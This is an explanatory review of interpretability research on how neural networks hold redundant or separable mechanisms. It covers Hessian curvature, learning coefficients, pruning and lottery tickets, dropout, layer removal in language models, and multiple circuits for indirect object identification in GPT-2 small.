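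They then tried to find a mechanism without such information. Splitting up the top eigenvectors of the combined loss did not work, possibly because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues are not unique. If two mechanisms each need one direction and the loss curves equally in both, any rotated pair of directions describes the curvature just as well, but each rotated direction mixes the two mechanisms. The frequencies in modular addition are especially likely to cause this problem because they are interchangeable.

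Sphere search is the method that did work on a small modular addition network. It pushes the weights away from the trained solution along selected Hessian directions, which strains all the circuits until one breaks. In the published example, the network's four circuits still formed recognisable circles after the weights had moved 10 units. After 15 units, one circle had broken and the other three remained. The researchers could then identify the directions that belonged to the broken circuit.

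This result is striking for a method that starts with no knowledge of the mechanisms. But it comes from a very simple and symmetric task, and the researchers considered it the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models. They also tried the method on the digit-and-pattern network, where the results were promising but inconclusive.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. They estimated that the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while the computation needed to find Hessian eigenvalues grows roughly with the square of that number. A network with 100 times as many weights would therefore need about 10,000 times as much computation for the Hessian. They suggested analysing large models one layer or subsystem at a time.

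In the essay, the researchers promised technical follow-ups on the independence test and the search. They published related experiments in October 2023, and *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion from the same month, mentions another write-up in progress. A later series of posts, including *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, returns to circuits in modular addition. A reader asked in a comment on the original essay whether sphere search had ever been explained, and it seems no full account has appeared.

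### How many weights have to be right?

The October 2023 experiments used the learning coefficient, a measure of how many weights must effectively be right for a network to perform as well as it does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines it through the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

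ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

If the loss rises quadratically in some direction, the weights can move a distance proportional to √ε before the loss exceeds the limit, so that direction adds ½ to λ. A direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If the data fix 100 of a network's 1,000 weights and leave the rest free, λ is 50. Changing the units of the weights changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian but not λ.

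Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They add noise to the weights and let them wander near the trained solution, with a pull towards low loss and towards the starting point. The estimate, in the form that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives for transformers, is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

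where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. When the loss is a parabola, each direction that the data fix raises the average by about 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ counts ½ for each one.

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* estimates the learning coefficient of networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. The estimates were almost exactly proportional to p, at about 8p, which is twice the 4p that the researchers calculated for a single circuit. The largest network had more than three times as many weights as the smallest, but its estimates were only slightly higher.

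The number of circuits had little effect on the coefficient. At the largest prime, 53, different runs learned between four and seven single-frequency circuits, but their coefficients were all within about 10% of each other. If every circuit had added its own requirement, runs with seven circuits would have had coefficients 75% higher than runs with four.

### Why extra circuits may not add to the count

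A toy example shows how this could happen. Let a be the error in circuit A's only weight and b the error in circuit B's. If the network needs both circuits, the loss might be

a² + b²

This bends in two directions, so the Hessian has rank 2, meaning two nonzero eigenvalues, and λ is 1. If either circuit is enough, the loss might instead be

a²b²

which is zero whenever at least one circuit is exactly right. At the point where both are right, all the second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian has rank 0. But λ is ½, the same as for a single circuit with loss a². Adding a third circuit that is also enough alone gives a²b²c², and λ is still ½.

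The Hessian's rank therefore grows with the number of circuits if the network needs them all, and drops to zero if any one of them is enough. The learning coefficient can stay the same because it also counts the nearby solutions in which one circuit works and the others do not. The researchers tentatively explain their result this way, and suggest that the coefficient was about twice the value for one circuit because the network needs at least two.

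They also point out problems with this account. A network with several circuits usually has a much lower loss than the product formula predicts. They expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only for moderate penalties on the weights. A strong penalty makes each circuit weak, so the network needs more of them and the coefficient should rise with their number. They expect the estimate to fail when the penalty is very weak.

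The result is better evidence of redundancy than of independence. It suggests that, within the error limit used for sampling, many nearby solutions have only some of their circuits intact. It does not show whether damaging one circuit changes how another works. A stricter error limit could also change the result, as noise did in the earlier example with three frequencies.

The researchers compared these networks with others that could only memorise. They replaced addition with a random table in which the order of the two numbers made no difference. Such a table has no rule to discover, so the network has to store the answers for its 0.8p² training pairs. Up to p = 25, the coefficient matched 0.8p² almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. A network that has learned to add needs only its codes for the p numbers and the weights that use them, so its coefficient grows in proportion to p.

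The match was worse for larger tables, probably because the networks no longer reached a loss close to zero. When the researchers tracked an addition network during training, the estimate also reflected the change from memorising to generalising, even though they calculated it from the training data alone.

### Tests on larger models

The later work closest to the Hessian separation is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which divides the weights of language models into directions with high and low curvature, using an approximation to the Hessian that is practical for large networks. High-curvature directions tend to matter for many examples, while flatter ones may matter for only a few. Arithmetic relied on directions much like those for memorised text, while logical reasoning showed the opposite pattern. The method separates kinds of ability to some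 degree, but it does not test whether two particular mechanisms are independent.

Researchers have also estimated learning coefficients in models with up to 9 billion weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that none of those studies had an independently known mechanism to compare the estimates with. They used ablations and other interventions to find one in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. It is a circuit of 26 components that closes nested brackets.

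They found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. They therefore kept the samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They also analysed one attention head or MLP at a time, and calculated how the Hessian acts on chosen directions instead of computing the full matrix.

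At the end of training, the learning-coefficient estimates ranked the model's 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The estimates can help identify important components, but how well they do so depends heavily on the task.

The estimates were much less useful for detecting redundancy. The eight attention heads in the model's first layer are redundant as a group, because removing them all does far more damage than the single removals added together. During training, changes in the heads' summed curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their single ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. The group's joint learning coefficient was 5.8% lower than the sum for the separate heads, a much smaller reduction than the formula predicts for circuits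 that are each enough alone. One likely reason is that the restricted samples exclude weight settings in which some of the heads have stopped working.

Ji and colleagues also tested pairs of components, using curvature to measure how changing one alters the model's response to the other. They compared this measure with the damage from removing both components, minus the damage expected if their effects on the logits simply added. The subtraction avoids mistaking a nonlinear relation between logits and damage for a real interaction. Over training, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs within the circuit, compared with 0.05 for other pairs. Curvature contains some information about which components depend on each other, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace removing both and measuring the damage.

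## How much of a network is spare, and what does the spare part do?

Researchers can often delete much of a trained network without lowering its accuracy. The deleted neurons may have had outgoing weights too small to affect the output much, or they may have been copies of neurons that remain. The network may also have spread one computation across so many neurons that it can lose some of them and still give the right answer.

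The table shows how to tell these cases apart within a layer.

| Spare capacity | Outgoing weights | Effect of deleting neurons | Can a small group of neurons reconstruct the activity of the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused neurons | Close to zero for the unused ones | No loss if the weakest go first | Not necessarily |
| Copies | Similar | Little loss while one full copy remains | Yes |
| Thinly spread computation | Similar | Each deletion weakens the answer slightly | No |

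Testing whether one part of a network can be reconstructed from another separates copies from a thinly spread computation, because a copy contains everything the other copies contain. In the idealised addition network of He and colleagues, for example, neurons that share a frequency are not copies, because they have different phases. Deletion alone does not clearly separate the two cases, because accuracy can fall slowly in both.

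### One algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

The amount of spare capacity depends on how a network is trained as well as on its task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, using networks that add numbers modulo 31 and have 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers. They measured how evenly the first hidden layer shares its work with the participation ratio:

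PR = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n · Σ aⱼ²)

Here n is the number of neurons and aⱼ is the strength of neuron j's outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Multiplying PR by n gives an effective number of neurons. With four neurons, it works as follows:

| Outgoing strengths | Participation ratio | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
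| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Standard training with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, gave about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing strengths below a tenth of the average. Rescaling the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same size for every neuron, while keeping its direction, gave 254 effective neurons and left none nearly unused. Both kinds of network used the same circle-based algorithm.

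Test accuracy was 99.8% with standard training and 97.6% with equal signals. Spreading the computation does not seem to require this drop in accuracy. When the researchers switched to equal signals after a network had learned to add, the participation ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.99 and accuracy stayed at 99.7%.

Outgoing weights can be misleading, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's answers. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the right answer's logit changed. The participation ratio of these changes was 0.42 with standard training and 0.80 with equal signals, so the neurons' contributions were more even with equal signals, though less even than the weights suggest.

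A network can also use many more neurons than it needs. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the effective number of neurons was 332 with standard training and 2,046 with equal signals. The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time, always the one whose removal did the least harm on the training data. On average, 73 neurons were enough for 95% accuracy in the standard networks and 171 in the equal-signal networks. This does not show that the deleted neurons held copies.

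### Why neurons fall out of use

A neuron falls out of use when its gradient, the learning signal, is small compared with its weight decay. In the standard setup, the program adds the decay term to the gradient, and Adam then rescales the sum so that even a small sum produces a step of normal size. If the gradient is only a tenth of the decay term, that step mostly shrinks the neuron's weights.

Sager and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the two terms separately for each neuron.

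| Learning signal | Decay term | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.61 | 84 |
| Made equal | Unchanged | 0.99 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratios | 0.99 | 0 |
| Made equal | Rescaled to keep the original ratios | 0.57 | 92 |

Making the learning signals equal had no effect when the ratios stayed the same, and changing only the decay had the full effect, which is strong evidence that the ratio matters. The adjustment also has to be made separately for each neuron. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, the participation ratio stayed close to 0.60.

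The computation became concentrated in fewer neurons while the networks were learning to generalise. When the networks first fitted their training data, the participation ratio was still at least 0.997. By the time they could answer 95% of the new sums, it had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67.

Other networks have far fewer unused neurons. A small classifier of handwritten digits had a participation ratio of 0.99 with standard training. In a language model with 30 million weights, trained on simple stories, 24% of the MLP neurons were nearly unused under the standard setup. Balancing each neuron's decay against its learning signal reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's predictions. With AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies decay separately from the rescaled gradient, the share was 0.9% and the predictions were better still. The training method is therefore partly responsible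 for a large pool of unused neurons, and finding one in a small addition network is weak evidence about language models trained in another way.

### Surviving damage or learning something new

Concentrated and spread-out networks have different advantages. The table compares them on addition modulo 31. Adaptation time is the number of passes through the data a network needs to reach 90% accuracy on a new operation.

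| Test | Standard training | Equal learning signals | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while 0–80% of neurons are deleted at random | 67% | 77% | – |
| Neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 50%, most important first | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of neurons deleted with accuracy still at least 90%, weakest first | 62% | 20% | – |
| Adaptation to subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
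| Adaptation to multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The spread-out networks survive random deletion better because no small group of neurons performs most of the computation. The concentrated networks are easier to compress because their unused neurons can be removed without hurting performance.

Those unused neurons also help with subtraction, which uses the same circles as addition but combines them differently. Networks with unused neurons adapted to subtraction in 652 passes, while the spread-out networks took 1,480. When Sager and colleagues deleted the unused neurons before retraining, adaptation took 1,204 passes, so those neurons account for about two thirds of the difference. They gave no advantage on a task such as a + b + 7, for which the network can keep its hidden neurons as they are and change only how it computes the answer from them. They also did not make addition a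 useful starting point for multiplication, which needs different features.

### Pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning, which deletes weights or neurons from a trained network, provided the oldest evidence that networks have spare capacity. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large, randomly initialized network already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task by itself. This subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, must match the full network's accuracy after no more training than the full network received.

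*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes the usual search for winning tickets, which repeats the same steps over several rounds. Each round trains the network, deletes the smallest weights (typically 20% of those left) and resets the others to their starting values. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain. *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group* (2023) reports that the original winning tickets contained less than 10–20% of the weights. In deeper networks, resetting the weights to their values from early in training works better than resetting them to their starting values.

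A winning ticket shows that most of the weights were unnecessary for learning the task, but not what they did in the trained full network. They might have been unused, duplicated what other weights did, or done something that the remaining weights learned to do during retraining. Finding out would require ablating them without retraining.

The hypothesis has been less useful in practice than hoped. Finding tickets early was meant to reduce the computation needed for training, but the search requires training the network many times. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) notes that the best search methods still require a prohibitive amount of computation, while the less demanding ones lose accuracy and fail basic checks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) quotes Frankle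 as saying, "Today I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

Later work found that some tickets need no training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an experiment in which deleting connections from a large, untrained image network left a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller, trained network.

A trained language model may be able to learn something more by changing almost any small set of its weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to improve small models at mathematics and sorting while changing only a random 1% of the weights. Nearly all of the 20 random sets they tried did at least as well as training every weight. Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

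Any two of these sets had almost no weights in common, so the experiment shows that a model can be adjusted in many interchangeable ways. This is a different kind of redundancy from having several parts that can each do the task. The experiment doesn't show that the models contained 20 separate mechanisms, because the other 99% of the weights were frozen, not deleted, and still did most of the computation.

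### Copies in wide networks

The clearest evidence for copies comes from wide image classifiers. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues deleted all but a random group of neurons from the last hidden layer, then tested the network without retraining it, repeating this with different groups.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons needed to fit the training data | Approximate number of copies |
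|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

Random groups larger than the size in the third column still classified almost all the training images correctly. A linear formula could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from such a group's activity, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise. These groups therefore meet the test for copies.

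The copies still improve accuracy, because the network averages out their noise. The gap between the network's test error and that of a large ensemble shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. Quadrupling the neurons therefore roughly halved the gap, as one would expect if the neurons' errors were independent. *Shannon observables* (2025), which measures how information about a digit's identity is distributed among neurons, also suggests that larger networks have more room for redundancy.

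Copies appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training images. In one network, the full layer reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. The random groups reached it over the next 20 passes, while the test error fell slightly. Copying therefore continued after the full network had stopped making training errors.

These groups are not fully independent mechanisms. They all receive input from the same earlier layers, so damage to those layers would affect every group. They also have no fixed boundaries, since almost any large enough random selection of neurons will work.

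### Several networks inside one

If a network has room to spare, it should be possible to train several complete solutions inside it. Renn, Sotnek and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis* with a network that recognises items of clothing. They divided it into five subnetworks with no weights in common and trained each on the same task. Four of the subnetworks reached 90% accuracy and the fifth reached 92%, the same as the full network trained normally.

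These five subnetworks are fully or almost fully redundant. Averaging their answers gave 92%, no better than the best subnetwork alone, which suggests that they made many of the same mistakes. The researchers built this redundancy deliberately, so the experiment shows that the network had room for five solutions but doesn't show that ordinary training would have produced them.

In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) use training to divide a network into subnetworks. The network receives three images at once and classifies each with a separate output. During training, the images are chosen independently, so the features of one are useless for classifying another. At test time, the network receives three copies of the same image and averages the three answers.

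The researchers checked whether the subnetworks had separated by changing one of the three input images at a time and recording which neurons responded. Almost every neuron responded to only one image. A network with three outputs but only one input image gave three nearly identical answers, so extra outputs alone did not produce separate solutions.

The network with three subnetworks was 82.0% accurate on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network of almost exactly the same size. An ensemble of four full networks reached 82.7% but took about four times as long to run. Each added subnetwork made the others slightly less accurate, and the average of their predictions was most accurate with two to four subnetworks.

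The method worked less well when the network had little spare capacity. A standard classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, could not support even two independent subnetworks. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5% only when the two inputs were often the same image during training, which let the subnetworks share features. Stronger L1 or L2 penalties also harmed networks with several subnetworks more than ordinary ones.

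One method in *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (Whitaker, 2023) divides a trained network into smaller ones with different weights, trains each briefly and averages their outputs. Whitaker argues that a large enough network contains vast numbers of equally capable subnetworks, so there is no single best one to look for.

### Why dropout rewards duplication

Dropout disables a random selection of neurons at each training step, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. A short calculation shows why this favours copies. Suppose an output must equal 4 and neuron i contributes cᵢ to it. Each neuron is disabled with probability q, and the program scales up the others so that the average output stays at 4. Random deletions then add this much to the average squared error:

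q/(1 − q) · Σ cᵢ²

With q = 0.5, the fraction equals 1. One neuron that contributes the full 4 adds an error of 16, while four copies that contribute 1 each add a total of 4. Dividing a signal equally among n copies divides the extra error by n. An L1 penalty on connections has the opposite effect.

In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) derive a penalty of the same form for linear networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron adds to the penalty the squared size of its incoming weights times the squared size of its outgoing weights. They show that dropout tends to make this product equal for all neurons. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) found in experiments that the neurons' incoming weights gathered around a few shared directions, so many neurons became near-copies of each other.

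The formula depends only on how much each neuron contributes, so dropout can also favor different mechanisms that support the same answer. If a snout neuron and an ear neuron each contribute 2, the extra error is 8 instead of 16. So dropout might help a breed classifier keep both detectors.

Dropout can also make neurons depend on each other. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that dropout sometimes produces negative weights even when the right output is a positive multiple of the inputs, so some contributions partly cancel others.

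In the addition networks of Sager and colleagues, disabling 10% of the neurons during training raised the participation ratio to 0.95, and disabling half raised it to 0.99. These networks survived random deletion about as well as, or slightly better than, those trained with equal learning signals. The participation ratio cannot show whether their neurons were copies or shared one computation.

### Which abilities fail first when layers go

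Dense language models also seem to have spare layers, but the number depends heavily on the test. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion weights. One method removed the layers that changed their input least. The researchers then retrained the smaller models on answers written by the original models.

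After some of its layers were removed and it was retrained, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require writing an answer, including mathematics, code and summaries. Judged by multiple-choice tests alone, the removed layers would have looked almost entirely redundant.

Arithmetic and bracket matching were among the first abilities to decline with pruning. On problems as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining restored it only to 51.1%. In one word problem, a pruned model set up the calculation correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364. Pruning also roughly halved one model's accuracy at supplying a missing closing bracket. Summarization was more robust. Removing a single layer usually changed the quality of summaries little, while some layers were essential for mathematics or code.

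Long answers give small errors more chances to build up, but this cannot explain the whole loss. The simple arithmetic test required only a one-digit answer, and one model's accuracy still fell from 96% to 37%. Retraining raised it to 74%.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on which layer it is. Some early layers in a Qwen model and some deeper ones in Llama were nearly dispensable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports sharp drops on mathematical word problems when middle or deep layers are missing. The models Shrestha and colleagues tested kept 85–90% of their performance and ran 10–15% faster with only two layers removed.

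More retraining helped only partly. Removing eight layers cut Llama's score on mathematical word problems from 79.3% to 0.9%, and it recovered to at most 51.5%, even when the researchers retrained all the remaining weights on problems of the same kind. On Qwen, about ten times as much general retraining data improved mathematics but made some other tasks worse, so average performance on written answers hardly changed. If the remaining layers had contained complete copies of the lost computations, the models should have needed much less retraining to recover.

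## Does a language model have one mechanism per behaviour or many?

A model that can still do a task after losing several layers must have kept at least one working mechanism for it, but it may have had others. Researchers have looked for multiple mechanisms most closely in GPT-2 small, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

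### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out a circuit for this task by hand. On their sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one left.

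To find the heads that carry out this rule, they worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced one attention head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The change could reach the logits directly, but not through other attention heads. If the lead of "Mary" fell, the head had been supplying evidence for "Mary". They then searched in the same way for earlier heads that affected this one, and so on. This method, path patching, led to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Three groups do most of the work:

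- *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has already appeared.
- *S-inhibition heads* use this signal to stop later heads from attending to "John", the subject of the sentence.
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Two more heads, the *negative name movers*, also attend to names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads limit the model's confidence, since confident mistakes incur a high training loss. The circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, though it failed the most demanding of their tests.

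### When other parts make up for a loss

The circuit also includes the eight *backup name movers* from the double ablation by Gong and colleagues. These contributed more once the three main name movers were removed, which made up for about two thirds of the damage.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights and named it *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. They gave the model factual prompts and measured each layer's importance by how much it directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and by how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. If no later layer compensated, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, and larger if later layers also used the missing output, but it was smaller for most layers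 and prompts.

In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the disabled layer, and most other attention layers hardly changed. Dropout cannot be the cause, because the developers did not use it to train this model.

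MLPs can partly compensate for a missing layer without a backup mechanism. Suppose the earlier layers raise an answer's logit by 4 and a later MLP subtracts half of that, leaving 2. If we remove a layer that contributed 2 of the 4, the MLP subtracts only 1, leaving 1. The logit falls by 1 instead of 2, even though no other part of the model supplies new evidence for the answer. Rescaling the residual stream can have a similar effect. Such self-repair is therefore weak evidence that a model has a second way of finding the answer.

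### Two circuits with few connections in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the same task, and that these are active in normal use rather than serving as backups. They describe the model as a graph with about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to another. A circuit is a set of these edges. To test a circuit, they set all edges outside it to zero and check whether the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

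Automatic searches usually return a single circuit. They average each edge's importance over all the examples, so, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, they cannot reveal whether a model handles different examples in different ways. Chen and colleagues instead repeat the search and discourage it from reusing edges. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, which the function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the circuit is to include the edge. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise

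L = L(fidelity) + λₛ·L(sparsity) + λ_c·L(completeness) + λₒ·L(overlap)

The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task, and the sparsity term is low when the circuit has few edges. The completeness term favours circuits whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task. The overlap term is the new part:

L(overlap) = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges already in use

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole model. Reusing an edge adds to the loss, so the search does it only when this helps enough with the other terms. The method produced these two circuits:

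| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, or 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starts gave circuits that shared 18.5% of their combined edges. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python code, pairs of circuits found with the penalty shared between 5.1% and 11.0%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

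The two circuits differ much less in their components than in their edges. A contains 68% of the model's components and B contains 73%, and of the components that appear in at least one circuit, 64% appear in both. The circuits therefore connect many of the same heads and MLPs in different ways. Since a head's output can reach a later head directly or through an MLP, circuits with different edges could carry the same signal.

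### Twenty circuits and what they share

When Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search 20 times, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

This measure exaggerates the variety, because adding circuits can only shrink the set of edges common to all of them and enlarge the combined set. Comparing the circuits with random sets of edges is more informative. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and would cover about 14,300 edges between them. The actual circuits cover about half as many, so the search repeatedly selects edges from the same part of the model.

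The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits are over 90% accurate by themselves, and without them the model performs close to chance. The circuits therefore share a small circuit that can do most of the task alone. Counting edges gives these 11 the same weight as hundreds of others that may matter far less.

An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a circuit of only three edges that was 86.7% accurate. These edges connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and that head to the output. Surprisingly, this head is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, so in the full model it makes the right answer less likely.

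A likely explanation is that the head behaves differently in the circuit than in the full model. An attention head's query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it copies. The three-edge circuit keeps only the value input, so the head should attend equally to every word. If it then lowers a name's logit each time the name appears, the logit of "John", which appears twice, falls about twice as far as that of "Mary". The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, even though the same head lowers the logit of "Mary" in the full model.

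Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the drop after removing a second must have another cause. Perhaps removing two edges disturbs the rest of the model.

When the search could not use any of the three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. After the researchers divided the sentences by the order of the names, the search did find small, accurate circuits without those edges. The researchers conclude that none of the three is indispensable. But dividing the sentences makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed from position alone, without detecting which name appears twice.

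### Why does the model fail without circuit A?

If A and B were fully redundant, the model should still choose the right name after losing either one. But without A, the model's accuracy is 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges are still in place. There are at least three possible causes.

The 96 *shared edges* may be essential to both circuits. The results for the 11-edge and three-edge circuits make this plausible, since removing the three-edge chain from Chen and colleagues' circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. If so, A and B are two versions of a circuit with a common core, and only the parts outside the core could be redundant. Removing only the 1,062 edges unique to A would test this. If accuracy stayed high, the shared edges would be responsible for the failure.

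*Interference* is another possibility. B was 100% accurate when every other edge was zero, but in the model without A, B's remaining edges operate alongside about 30,000 others. Some of these may favour the wrong name, as the negative name movers do, and A may normally outweigh them. B would then be sufficient in isolation but not inside the model, which is not enough to call it redundant in practice. One could check this by starting with B alone and gradually restoring the other edges, except those that belong only to A.

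The search itself may also be responsible, because its completeness term rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail. If a model contained two separate circuits that could each do the task alone, removing one would leave accuracy high, so that circuit would score badly on completeness. The search would then favour a different circuit, or add edges from the second one until removing them all caused a failure. The 46% is therefore partly a product of what the search optimises, and it does not rule out redundancy elsewhere in the model. Repeating the search without the completeness term would show how much the term affects the result.

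These causes can operate together. A search that rewards failure would tend to include in both circuits any edge the whole model depends on.

### Does mathematics guarantee many circuits?

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for expecting many circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. A large model has so many possible circuits that some of them must have nearly the same effect.

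Suppose, for example, that a model has 20 edges, each of which adds between −1 and 1 to one logit, and that any 10 of them form a circuit. There are 184,756 such circuits, with sums between −10 and 10. Rounding the sums to the nearest 0.01 leaves 2,001 possible values, so at least 93 circuits must share a value. If fewer circuits than that overlap heavily with any given circuit, two circuits in the group must have few edges in common. Small differences between their sums don't change the answer as long as the right name has a large enough lead.

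However, the argument shows only that two circuits have nearly the same effect as each other, not that either has the same effect as the full model. Both could differ from the model in the same way. The proof fills this gap by assuming that every circuit it covers has logits close to the model's, which is most of what it would need to prove.

The counting argument is also much harder to apply to more than one prompt. With two prompts, the example has about 4 million possible pairs of rounded values, far more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits need to match. The proof uses a simpler graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 removable edges, and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each prompt had only two possible rounded values, 156 prompts would allow enough combinations that every circuit could have a different one. Matching circuits may well exist, because effects on similar prompts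 are related, but the counting argument does not guarantee them for a realistic set of prompts.

Finally, the assumption that effects add is most reasonable for small changes, and setting 96% of a model's edges to zero is a very large change.

### Different circuits with a common core

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found circuits with different edges, but they conclude in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that these circuits perform the same computation. In their main task, which was copying, a prompt contains a random sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and the model has to supply the sequence's next word. They took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion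 weights, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined edges, only slightly less than the 39% shared by circuits from the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new examples, rather than from differences in how the model handles rare and common words. The circuits were also only about 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on the other conditions than on their own.

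The edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. This core contains many of the heads already known to copy sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it.

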